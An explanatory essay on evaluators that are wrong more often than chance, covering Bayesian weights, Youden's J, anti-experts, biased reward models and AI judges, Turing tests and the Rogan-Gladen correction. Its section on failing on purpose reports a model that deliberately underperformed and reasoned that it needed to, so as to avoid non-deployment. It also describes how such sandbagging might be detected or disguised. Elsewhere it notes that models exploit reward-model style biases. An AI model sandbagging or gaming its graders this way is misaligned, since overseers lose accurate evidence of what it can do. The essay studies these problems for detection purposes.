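# Consistently Wrong Evaluators: What Their Errors Reveal and How Reversing Them Is Exploited

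## What a wrong verdict can tell you

An evaluator is any person, instrument or AI system that gives a verdict on a question, such as a radiologist reading a scan, a smoke alarm, a market commentator, or a language model grading another model's answers. A consistently wrong evaluator answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly more than half the time, in a stable pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can take the opposite answer and be right more than half the time. Counting a verdict as evidence for the opposite answer is called inversion. The idea appears in medical testing, crowdsourcing, finance and the training of AI systems. Inversion becomes less reliable when the evaluator knows that others invert its verdicts and has a stake in the outcome.

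### Two possible answers

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and three evaluators all judge it "true". Evaluator A is right 90% of the time, B 10% and C 50%, whether the claim is true or false. Bayes' rule compares how often an evaluator says "true" when the claim is true with how often it says "true" when the claim is false. For A, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), so the claim is now 90% likely to be true. For B, the two rates are reversed, so the claim is 90% likely to be false. B's verdict therefore changes the probability as much as A's does, in the opposite direction. C's verdict carries no information, so the probability stays at 50%.

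How much you can learn from a verdict depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdict if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A's "true" has a ratio of 9, B's has 1/9 and C's has 1. Multiplying any prior odds by the ratio gives the posterior odds. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, work through a blood-sugar test for diabetes in a population where one person in ten has the disease. The test comes back positive for 60% of diabetics and 5% of healthy people, so a positive result has a ratio of 12 and raises the probability of diabetes from 10% to 57%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.42 and lowers it to about 5%. If a laboratory's printer swapped the two labels, "negative" would have the ratio of 12 and "positive" would have 0.42. The printed result would be wrong for more than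 nine patients in ten, but a doctor who knew about the swap would learn as much from it as from a correctly labelled one.

Because odds multiply, their logarithms add, so it is convenient to give an evaluator with accuracy p the log-odds weight ln(p/(1−p)). This is about +2.2 for A, −2.2 for B and zero for C. To combine several verdicts, we count "true" as +1 and "false" as −1, multiply each by its evaluator's weight, and add the results. If A returns "true" and B returns "false", the sum is 4.4, which corresponds to odds of 81 to 1, or a probability just under 99%. The sum is valid only if the evaluators' errors are independent given the truth. Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, use this weight to combine reports from machines that train a neural network together, some of them under an attacker's control. The weight automatically becomes negative once a machine's error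 rate passes one half, and Park and Lee argue that discarding such a machine's reports wastes information.

With an even prior, one verdict from an evaluator with accuracy p supplies 1 − H(p) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the verdict. One bit settles a yes-or-no question. A and B each supply 0.53 bits, and C supplies none. The curve is very flat near 50%, so an evaluator with an accuracy of 60% or 40% supplies only 0.03 bits. Inverting verdicts is therefore of little use unless the evaluator is wrong much more than half the time.

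### Noise, lean, error and lying

People easily confuse consistent error with three other things: noise, a lean in one direction, and lying.

C produces noise. Someone who guesses on a two-answer question is right half the time, so the guess deserves no weight in either direction. People seem to find this hard to accept. In *Failing to ignore the ignorant*, Vaz and Mata (2022) gave 101 people twenty difficult history questions with two options each. Each question came with the answer of another person, described as either an expert in history or completely ignorant of it. Participants gave the expert's answer 8.1 times out of ten and the ignorant person's 4.4 times, so they slightly inverted a verdict they should have ignored. In a later experiment, with questions on art and culture, students expected an ignorant person to get 2.75 answers out of ten right. Someone who knew nothing would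 average five, and anyone who reliably scored 2.75 would have to know a fair amount about art and have it backwards. Zack_M_Davis makes the same point about arguments in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, which says that faulty reasoning does not lead to conclusions so reliably false that one can simply negate them.

A lean toward one verdict is harder to tell apart from consistent error. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges typically passed more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Describing such a judge takes both its sensitivity, the share of good items it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad items it rejects. Each verdict then has its own likelihood ratio,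 and a single log-odds weight no longer fits. At 96% and 25%, a pass is only 1.3 times as probable for valid feedback as for invalid. A rejection is about six times as probable for invalid feedback as for valid, so the judge's rare rejections are more informative than its passes.

Youden's J is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus one. It distinguishes an evaluator that favors one verdict from one that is systematically wrong. It ranges from −1 to 1, where zero means the evaluator is guessing and a negative value means it makes systematic errors that flipping its verdicts would correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J, or the equivalent average of the two rates, for choosing among AI judges.

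| Evaluator | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Likelihood ratio of "true" | Likelihood ratio of "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 9 | 0.11 |
| C, guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge that leans towards passing | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| B, wrong 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.11 | 9 |

A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that such a judge gives a perfect score regardless of the tested model's true accuracy.

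Plain accuracy can be badly misleading here. Only about 7.5% of the feedback that human experts checked for Jain and colleagues was invalid, so a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time. On a batch in which 90% of the feedback is invalid, the same judge is right only 32% of the time. Inverting its verdicts would still be a mistake, because a pass from it remains weak evidence that the feedback is valid. It is more sensible to presume that nearly everything in the batch is invalid. When an evaluator leans toward one verdict, the decision to invert it should depend on the sign of J, not on accuracy.

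Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human preference, are a real but slightly tricky example of this. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests them on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and on its hard items the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. One leading model of the time scored 46.6% on those items, where guessing gives 50%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports 45.7%, 49.8% and 52.4% for three others, which is close to chance. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model that is right 87.6% of the time when style favours the correct answer and 42.4% when it favours the wrong one.

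A user can't invert that model on just the hard items, because a pair is hard only if the plainer answer is correct, and anyone who knows that doesn't need a reward model. The user can see only that one answer is plain and the other is styled. If the two are equally likely to be correct, the model of Wang and colleagues picks the styled answer 87.6% of the time when that answer is correct and 57.6% of the time when it is wrong, so J is 0.30. Choosing the styled answer gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its favour, and choosing the plain answer gives one of 3.4 in its favour. Either choice is therefore evidence for the chosen answer, and inverting it would do harm.

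An evaluator lies when its report differs from what it observed, so a liar can have almost any error rate. Park and Lee show that if an honest report would be wrong with probability e, and a dishonest evaluator reports the opposite of its observation with flip probability r, the error rate is e + r(1 − 2e). If e is 10%, a liar who always flips is wrong 90% of the time, like evaluator B, and is as useful as A to anyone who has noticed the pattern. A liar who flips half the time is wrong 50% of the time, like evaluator C. Nobody can tell from verdicts alone whether an evaluator is a liar who always flips or an honest observer with a miswired instrument.

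### More than two answers

An answer from an evaluator that is always wrong rules out one option, which identifies the correct answer if there were two options but leaves three possibilities if there were four. When four options are equally likely, an evaluator that is always right provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits. One that always picks a wrong option, at random among the three, provides log₂ 4 − log₂ 3, or about 0.42 bits, and raises the listener's chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in three. With ten options, the evaluator that is always right provides about 3.3 bits and the one that is always wrong about 0.15.

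Chance accuracy also falls as the number of options grows because, as Vaz and Mata note, a random guess among N options is right one time in N. An evaluator that gets 40% of four-option questions right is wrong more often than not, but still well above the 25% expected by chance. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the other three options when the evaluator is wrong, each of those has a 20% probability of being correct, and following the evaluator remains the best policy.

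The loss comes from the randomness of the errors, though, so an evaluator whose errors follow a rule avoids it. Suppose one always names the option after the correct one, and the first option when the last is correct. It is never right, but each verdict corresponds to exactly one correct answer, so it supplies the full 2 bits. In *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, Raykar and Yu built a score that distinguishes random errors from errors that follow a rule, in order to find paid online workers who label at random. For two categories their score is J squared, so a worker who flips every label scores 1, the same as a perfect worker, and a guesser scores zero. For more categories they tabulate how often a worker gives each label to items of each true category, with one row per true category. The score measures how much the rows differ, and a guesser's rows are identical. With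 four categories, their formula gives 1 for the worker who always names the next option and 0.11 for the worker who picks a wrong one at random.

### What inversion needs

Inversion depends on three conditions: a stable error rate, some way of knowing it, and an evaluator who does not respond to being inverted.

Whether an evaluator's accuracy is stable depends partly on what is held fixed. When Wang and colleagues trained their reward model five times on the same data, its accuracy on the hard items had a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points. When they reweighted the training data to reduce the lean and trained again, that accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Anyone who relied on the old figure would have wrongly expected the new model to do worse than chance. Jain and colleagues correct for their judges' lean by assuming that each judge's two rates are constant across the models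 whose work it judges, which they concede is a strong assumption. Averages can also hide a stable pattern. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time on one half of its subjects and 10% on the other half is right 50% of the time overall. Each of its verdicts gives 0.53 bits of information to someone who can tell the two halves apart and none to someone who can't.

Measuring an evaluator's error rate usually requires known-answer items, which are questions whose true answer the tester already has. Extreme error takes few items to detect. A guesser gets one or none right out of ten only about 1% of the time, so ten items can give strong evidence that an evaluator is B rather than a guesser. An accuracy of 42.4% takes roughly 170 items before its distance from 50% reaches two standard errors. Such items can take a lot of work to produce. Jain and colleagues spent an estimated 200 person-hours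 annotating the output of five additional models.

When the correct answers aren't known, one can compare each evaluator with the combined vote, as Park and Lee do. In their experiments with 15 machines, training went almost as well as with no attack as long as only a minority of the machines always flipped their votes. Training failed when nine did. Park and Lee's explanation is that the combined vote was then wrong more often than right, so it could no longer show which machines were wrong.

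The third condition holds for a printer that swaps its labels, because it will keep swapping them however many doctors correct for it. But a person might change their behavior in response, and so might an AI system that can work out how people use its verdicts. An evaluator that wants the listener to reach the wrong answer can start telling the truth once it learns that the listener inverts its verdicts. Park and Lee's finding that constant flipping does no damage depends on attackers whose flip probability never changes during training.

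The sign of an evaluator's error matters a good deal to anyone who relies on overseers, which are evaluators whose verdicts govern what another system may do. AI developers use judges to compare, for instance, how often models break safety rules, and these comparisons inform release decisions. Collot and colleagues show that the difference a judge measures between two models equals J times the true difference. If J is 0.6, a true gap of ten percentage points appears as six, and if J is zero, the gap disappears. If J is −0.2, the model that breaks the rules more often appears two points safer, and a developer who trusts the measurement would release the less safe model.

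## How an evaluator comes to be wrong more often than chance

A negative J is surprising because an evaluator with no information about a subject has a J of zero, and we would expect more information to raise it. For J to stay below zero, something must make the evaluator's verdicts correlate negatively with the right answers.

### Why foolishness is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in his December 2007 essay *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (Zack_M_Davis's LessWrong entry has the same title). Evaluator B, who is wrong 90% of the time, supplies as much information about the truth as A does. To be wrong that often, B, or someone who influences B, must have collected good evidence and drawn the correct conclusion before the answer was reversed. People who reason badly instead believe things because their friends do or because the idea is exciting, and those reasons are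 about equally likely to persuade them whether the belief is true or false. The likelihood ratio of their verdicts is therefore close to 1, and the right weight is zero. Giving such a person B's weight of −2.2 is as large a mistake as giving them A's weight of +2.2.

Yudkowsky argues that the many people who believe in flying saucers for embarrassing reasons would be evidence against the existence of aliens only if saucer cults were rarer in a world with aliens than in one without, for instance because the aliens suppressed them. A later reply on LessWrong, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, agrees that foolish believers can't make a claim less likely than it was before anyone asserted it. But learning about them can still lower your belief in the claim if you had already counted somebody's word as evidence for it.

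In the reply's example, two respected Mormon archaeologists publish on the same day. One claims to have evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other claims to have evidence that Zulus descend from Aboriginal Australians. The claims sound about equally unlikely. But Mormons already lean toward the Israelite theory for religious reasons, so the first archaeologist might well have published her claim regardless of what she found. Nobody has a motive to believe the Zulu theory, so the second presumably found some evidence. If you then learned that a large community of Mormons also reads the Zulu theory into scripture, the second paper would become much less interesting.

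Some invented numbers show how far belief should fall. Suppose the Zulu theory starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and a respected archaeologist is 50 times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. The paper then raises the odds to 1 to 20, or about 5%. After the news about the religious community, the ratio might fall from 50 to 2, which gives odds of 1 to 500, or about 0.2%. Belief has dropped by a factor of more than twenty but is still twice what it was before the paper. If the ratio fell to 1, belief would return to its starting point but go no lower.

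One commenter on the reply describes a case that does go lower. If many people badly want evidence for a claim and have found very little after years of looking, the evidence probably doesn't exist. That seems right, but the failed search counts against the claim, while the searchers' opinion still deserves no weight. Another commenter points out that probability theory allows for a speaker whose assertions are wrong more often than chance, such as a pathological liar.

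### Anti-experts

Philosophers use the term "anti-expert" for someone whose confident beliefs on a subject tend to be false. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish an unreliable faculty, which tracks the truth poorly, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. Someone who learns that her memory is unreliable should trust it less and rely more on other sources, but it is harder to adjust to learning that it is anti-reliable. Egan and Elga conclude that it can be reasonable to consider another person an anti-expert, but never oneself, whatever the evidence.

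To see why, suppose Ann is 90% confident that a company will fail, and then becomes convinced that she is an anti-expert about companies. She should infer that the company will probably survive. But if she becomes confident that it will survive, she should infer, by the same reasoning, that it will probably fail. She therefore can't consistently hold a confident opinion either way, and a person without confident beliefs isn't an anti-expert.

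Egan and Elga also prove bounds on how mistaken one can reasonably take oneself to be. A simple bound of this type uses squared error (the Brier score), which penalizes confidence p in a claim by (1−p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. If you hold the claim with confidence p, you expect a penalty of p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p), which never exceeds 1/4. Someone with no opinions, who answers "50%" to every question, also gets a penalty of 1/4. So if your beliefs are coherent and you know what they are, you can't expect to do worse than that person.

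Real people don't always meet those two requirements. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, denies that the conclusion holds for "agents like us" and describes cases in which people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. A possible example is a commuter who leaves a certain subway station every evening with a strong feeling that home is to the left, when it is to the right. If the feeling never goes away, she does well to conclude that her sense of direction is backward there and turn right. A defender of Egan and Elga could answer that the belief she acts on is correct and that she is using the feeling as evidence that home is the other way. The dispute depends largely on whether a stubborn feeling counts as a belief. Bommarito seems right that people can use this sort of self-knowledge, but the commuter can do so only because she can separate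 the feeling from her considered judgment.

An evaluator that learns of its own consistent error will usually correct it if it can, and its past verdicts then become a misleading guide to its accuracy. Consistent error lasts longest in evaluators that don't know about it, can't change, or want to be wrong.

### Cues that usually work

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will say yes. It is the state's largest and best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. A famous city is far more likely to be a capital than an obscure town, so people who judge by fame would do well on towns drawn at random, but they do badly on questions that a quizmaster picked because fame gives the wrong answer. The quizmaster, who knows the capital, supplies the information that Yudkowsky's argument requires by choosing the question.

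*RM-Bench* sets this kind of trap systematically for reward models. For most prompts, the same language model wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer, so that the correct one would not simply be the work of a better writer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons, and in three of them the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. One example asks about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence answer. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which made the sentence wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47, and adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised it to 4.66.

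Reward models get this preference from people. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in public collections of human preferences, the longer of two answers is the preferred one 56 to 63% of the time. That is a fairly weak cue, and reward models trained on the data exaggerate it. The 42.4% that Wang and colleagues measured on hard items is also an average over very different subjects:

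| Subject | Accuracy when style favors the right answer | Accuracy when styles match | Accuracy when style favors the wrong answer | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 0.20 |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% | 0.02 |
| Math | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, where refusing is right | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 0.96 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | 0.71 |

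The last column gives J for each subject, calculated the same way as the overall figure of 0.30. On hard math items the model is wrong almost four times in five, an extreme error rate for a model that was not trained to be wrong. Yet J is positive in every row. It is almost zero for code, because the model picks the more elaborate answer about seven times in ten, whether or not that answer is correct. A user who sees only the model's verdict learns almost nothing from it on code, and has no reason to invert it on any subject.

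General-purpose language models used as judges fall for the same cue. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 of them on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the superficially better answer is the worse one. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, even when each pair was scored in both orders to cancel any preference for position. Inverting the verdicts would raise this only to 54.4%. Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from a judge's internal activations, and it reached 84.6%. Part of that success may come from learning that the superficially better answer on LLMBar is the worse one, which is a kind of inversion. When they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels. So the judges seem to contain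 a good deal of information about which answer is better that their verdicts don't reflect. Where a judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, with no surface cue to mislead it, the probe had no advantage.

Developers can also train the error away. The state-of-the-art model that scored 46.6% on RM-Bench's hard items in 2024 belonged to the Skywork-Reward series. For later models in the series, whose developers selected the training data much more carefully, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports scores on the hard items from 54.8% for the smallest model to 93.5% for the best. Wang and colleagues' model, from September 2026, falls below 50% again because they deliberately started from an older Skywork dataset.

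### Things built to fool the judge

Difficult items can arise without anyone selecting them when what is being judged can adapt to the judge. Wang and colleagues note that language models readily exploit the biases of the reward models that train them. If elaborate formatting scores highly, a model learns to produce it, even when its answers are wrong.

The clearest measurements of people fooled in this way come from the Turing test, in which an interrogator talks to a human and a machine and has to say which is the human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators talked to both simultaneously for five minutes. When the language model GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Reversing each verdict would have correctly identified the human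 in 73% of the games. Interrogators picked LLaMa-3.1, another language model given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They picked the two baseline systems much less often, choosing ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%.

The interrogators did not need any hidden knowledge to be this wrong. Their verdicts were related to the truth because the researchers knew which player was the machine and had instructed it to seem human. Whether an outsider should reverse the verdicts therefore depends on the system. Reversing them works against GPT-4.5 but would be a serious mistake against GPT-4o, where interrogators were right 79% of the time. If the four systems appeared equally often and nobody knew which was playing, the interrogators would be right about 57% of the time, and the outsider should accept their verdicts.

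Other versions of the test give different rates. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, put no limit on the length of the conversation, and only one participant took the language model for the human. They conclude that claims of machines passing the test are premature. However, their model was GPT-4, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators usually identified even the later GPT-4o in five minutes, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. A test of GPT-4.5 or a newer model, with a persona and unlimited time, is still missing. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions where everyone both judged and was judged. The participants still sometimes took models for humans, and also made several unexpected mistakes.

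In a test with spoken dialogue reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were right 72.8% of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45.3% and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 62.8%. The AI average is weak evidence of anti-expertise, because a bias toward one answer could by itself produce an average below 50%. Several of the AI judges called most dialogues human, at least one leaned heavily the other way, and another was close to guessing. Only one of the test's three types of dialogue was between two humans. If the types were equally common and the other two counted as machine, a judge that called everything human would be right a third of the time and have a J of zero.

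### Failing on purpose

Some evaluators know the right answer and avoid it. Psychologists look for this in people who may be feigning memory loss, for example to win compensation after an accident. In a forced-choice test such as Tom Tombaugh's Test of Memory Malingering, the examiner shows the person 50 drawings, then presents each one beside a new drawing and asks which of the two appeared before. Someone with no memory of the drawings can only guess and will get about 25 right. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) states that a score significantly below chance requires more knowledge than a score at chance, because the person must recognize the right answer to avoid it.

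If an evaluator guesses on 50 two-choice items, the number it gets right follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. The chance of getting exactly k right is C(50, k)/2⁵⁰, where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 50. Adding up the terms from k = 0 to k = 17 gives a chance of about 1.6% that a guesser scores 17 or lower. The chance of 18 or lower is 3.2%.

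The probability that a person with 17 right is honest differs from the 1.6%, because it also depends on how common feigning is and how feigners behave. Suppose one examinee in ten feigns, half of the feigners score 17 or lower, and all the honest examinees have to guess. A score that low is then about 30 times as likely from a feigner as from an honest examinee (0.5/0.016), and it raises the probability of feigning from 10% to 77%. In practice, a score that low is much stronger evidence of feigning than this, because most honest patients remember something and score well above 25, so very few would score as low as 17.

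A score above 17 doesn't rule out feigning, though. A person who remembers all 50 drawings has to give at least 33 wrong answers to score 17 or lower. If feigners flip each answer from right to wrong with probability 0.7, the test catches about 78% of them. At 0.6 it catches about 24%. At 0.5, which a well-coached feigner aims for, their scores have the same distribution as a guesser's.

AI developers have a similar problem when they test what a model can do, since a model might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was told that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than it did without that instruction, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. As in a forced-choice test, a model that scores well below chance must have found the right answers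 in order to avoid them, so the low score reveals the ability. On a test of 50 questions with four options each, a guesser would average 25% and have about a 2% chance of getting 6 or fewer right.

So far this approach has caught very little. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried it on small language models instructed to underperform, and found that they drifted toward particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that none of 12 test conditions produced a score significantly below chance. A model that always picks the third of four options gets about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly, so its score looks like ignorance and only its pattern of choices reveals what it is doing. The follow-up therefore shuffles the options to see whether a model's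 choices stay with the position or move with the content. It also warns that a sophisticated enough model could imitate an honest weak one in both its score and its pattern of choices. These results show that a score at chance is poor evidence that an ability is absent, but they don't show how a stronger model would behave, because small models may just be bad at failing deliberately.

### Bad luck

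Some terrible track records are due to chance. If 1,000 people each guess on 50 yes-or-no questions, about 16 of them will get 17 or fewer right. Those 16 look like consistently wrong evaluators, and anyone who searches a large population for such evaluators will find people like them. On their next 50 questions they will average 25 right, because their guesses are unrelated to the truth. There are enough commentators on financial markets for this to be a real worry.

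A second test separates bad luck from real error quite well. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 people are guessing and the other ten are like evaluator B, wrong 90% of the time. In a first round of 50 questions, about 26 people will get 17 or fewer right, and about 16 of them will be guessers. Inverting all 26 people's later answers would give the right answer about 65% of the time, compared with 90% for the ten alone. In a second round of 50 new questions, the ten will almost certainly score that low again, and there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one of the 16 guessers will too.

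When a second round isn't possible, it helps to adjust a person's observed accuracy toward 50% to allow for luck. Suppose people's true accuracies cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Luck over 50 questions adds a standard deviation of about seven points. A person with 17 right has an observed accuracy of 34%, but the best estimate of their true accuracy is only a third as far from 50%, at about 45%. Their log-odds weight is then −0.21 instead of −0.66. Even this estimate assumes that the 50 questions are independent. Ten wrong predictions that all depended on the same recession should count as about one error.

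## Correcting an evaluator whose bias is known

Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too high. Anyone who knows this can subtract 2 kg and do as well as with a correct scale. You can find the error by weighing an object of known weight, which serves the same purpose as a known-answer item. But one object isn't enough, because a scale that shows 22 kg for a 20 kg weight might add 2 kg to everything or multiply everything by 1.1. An 80 kg person would see 82 kg in the first case and 88 kg in the second. Weighing a second object of a different known weight distinguishes the two. If the readings fluctuate, you also need several readings of each object, and the calibration is valid only until the scale changes.

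### Why a large known bias can be harmless

A known offset can be subtracted whatever its size, so only uncertainty about the offset adds error. *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) describes the resulting trade-off as a choice between well-informed and well-understood sources. One of its examples is election polling, where each pollster's methods tend to favor one party by some amount, called the house effect. A poll of 600 people has a sampling error of about two percentage points, and a poll of 2,400 about one. If the smaller pollster always overstates one party by four points, you can subtract the four and are left with an error of two. If the larger pollster's house effect is unknown, with a standard deviation of three points, its total error is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, so the smaller poll is the better guide even though it is more biased.

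In Sethi and Yildiz's model, each person starts with a prior belief about some quantity, receives a noisy signal of it, and states an opinion that blends the two. If the signal has precision π (one divided by its variance), the opinion is (prior mean + π × signal)/(1 + π). A listener who knows the speaker's prior mean can solve this for the signal. A listener who knows the prior mean only with precision v can still estimate the quantity, with an error variance of 1/π + 1/(π²v). This doesn't depend on the prior mean itself, so a speaker with extreme views is as useful as a moderate one if the listener knows their views equally well. If π = 2 and v = 0.25, the error variance is 1.5. It is only 1 for a speaker with π = 1 whose prior mean the listener knows exactly, so that speaker is the better choice despite having a less precise signal.

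Listening to someone also teaches you about their lean, and Sethi and Yildiz show that you learn more about it when you already have good information about the answer. People therefore tend to return to sources they have used before. If they know little enough about one another's leans at first, they can permanently stop listening to people who are better informed, and in a large population they will probably end up consulting only a tiny fraction of the possible experts.

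### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Yes-or-no verdicts can have the same two faults as the scale. An evaluator that passes or rejects items will pass some valid ones and some invalid ones, so

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

If nothing in the batch is valid, the evaluator still passes a share of 1 − specificity, which acts as an offset. As the true share rises from zero to one, the observed share changes by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is Youden's J and acts as a multiplier. Subtracting the offset and dividing by the multiplier gives

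true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people, which gives a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, partly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people. If the validation study had found no false positives, the estimate would be 5.7%, and if it had found two, −1%.

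The formula also works for a consistently wrong evaluator. Suppose evaluator B has a sensitivity and specificity of 10%, and 70% of the claims in a batch are true. B calls 34% of the claims true, made up of 7% that are true and 27% that are false. The correction gives (0.34 + 0.10 − 1)/(0.10 + 0.10 − 1), which is −0.56/−0.80, or 70%. The two negative signs cancel, so the formula corrects for the inversion without anyone having to decide to do so. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, but Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't need this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which analyzes the correction for AI judges, requires only that the denominator isn't zero.

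When J is zero, the evaluator passes valid and invalid items at the same rate, so its pass rate doesn't depend on the true share of valid items and no formula can recover that share. When J is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies every error. With a J of 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the observed share moves the result by 20 points. The variance grows as 1/J², so an evaluator with half the J needs about four times as much data for the same precision. A small validation study can also get the sign of J wrong. If the true J is 0.02, the study could easily measure −0.02, and the formula would then invert an evaluator that should barely be used.

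### A lenient judge

The 14 language models that Jain and colleagues used to judge feedback on student programs are natural candidates for correction because they lean so heavily toward passing it. Such a judge, with a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 25% and so a J of 0.21, passes 75% of a batch with no valid feedback and 96% of a batch with only valid feedback. If it passes 90% of a new batch, the true share of valid feedback is (0.90 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21, or about 71%.

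In a batch of 1,000 items, this means about 714 are valid, of which the judge passes 686, and 286 are invalid, of which it passes 214. The correction estimates how many items are invalid but doesn't identify them. A "valid" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.28, so it raises the probability that an item is valid only from 71% to 76%. An "invalid" verdict has a ratio of 6.25 in favor of invalidity and lowers that probability to 29%. The corrected share may be enough for a developer choosing between two models, but a student deciding whether to trust one piece of feedback learns very little from the judge's approval.

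*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the raw pass rate overstates the true share when the true share is below (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates it when the true share is above that point. At that point, the two kinds of error cancel. For the lenient judge it is about 95%, so the raw pass rate is too high for almost every model.

The corrected 71% is also much less certain than it looks. Suppose the developer measured the judge's two rates on 100 valid and 100 invalid items. The variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* would then give a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 89%, even with an unlimited number of new items to judge. If 7.5% of items were invalid, as in Jain and colleagues' data, a developer picking items at random would have to label about 1,300 to find 100 invalid ones.

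Jain and colleagues avoid some of this by fitting all the judges at once. Their 14 models both wrote and judged feedback, which gives 196 pass rates, one for each pairing of judge and writer. The 42 unknowns are a true share for each writer and a sensitivity and specificity for each judge. A regression finds the values that best reproduce the pass rates under Rogan and Gladen's equation. It also penalizes departures from human labels where these exist, weighting errors in specificity ten times as heavily as errors in sensitivity.

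Without human labels, the regression's largest error in estimating a writer's true share was 15.8 percentage points, hardly better than the worst single judge's 17.6 points. With labels for one writer, it matched the best rule for combining the judges' votes, which had a maximum error of 2.8 points. With labels for five writers, its largest error was 1.2 points.

That last figure makes the correction look slightly better than it is. Only six writers had human labels, so calibrating on five leaves one for testing, and the 1.2 is an average of six single errors instead of the largest of several. Five of the six writers also had true shares between 92.8% and 95.4%, so ignoring the judges and guessing that each writer matches the average of the other five would miss by only 2.3 points on average, though it would miss GPT-4, whose true share was 86.5%, by seven. Jain and colleagues report that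 with four or more labeled writers, even the regression's worst result beat the best voting rule, which was off by up to 4.4 points in that comparison. The corrected judges therefore seem to add information, but less than the drop from 15.8 to 1.2 suggests.

### Speaking against one's own lean

The lenient judge's rejections are stronger evidence than its passes because it so rarely rejects good feedback. Likewise, if an adviser who favors almost every military operation opposes one, a president has good reason to reconsider it. Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased foreign policy adviser can warn a leader about a proposal's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

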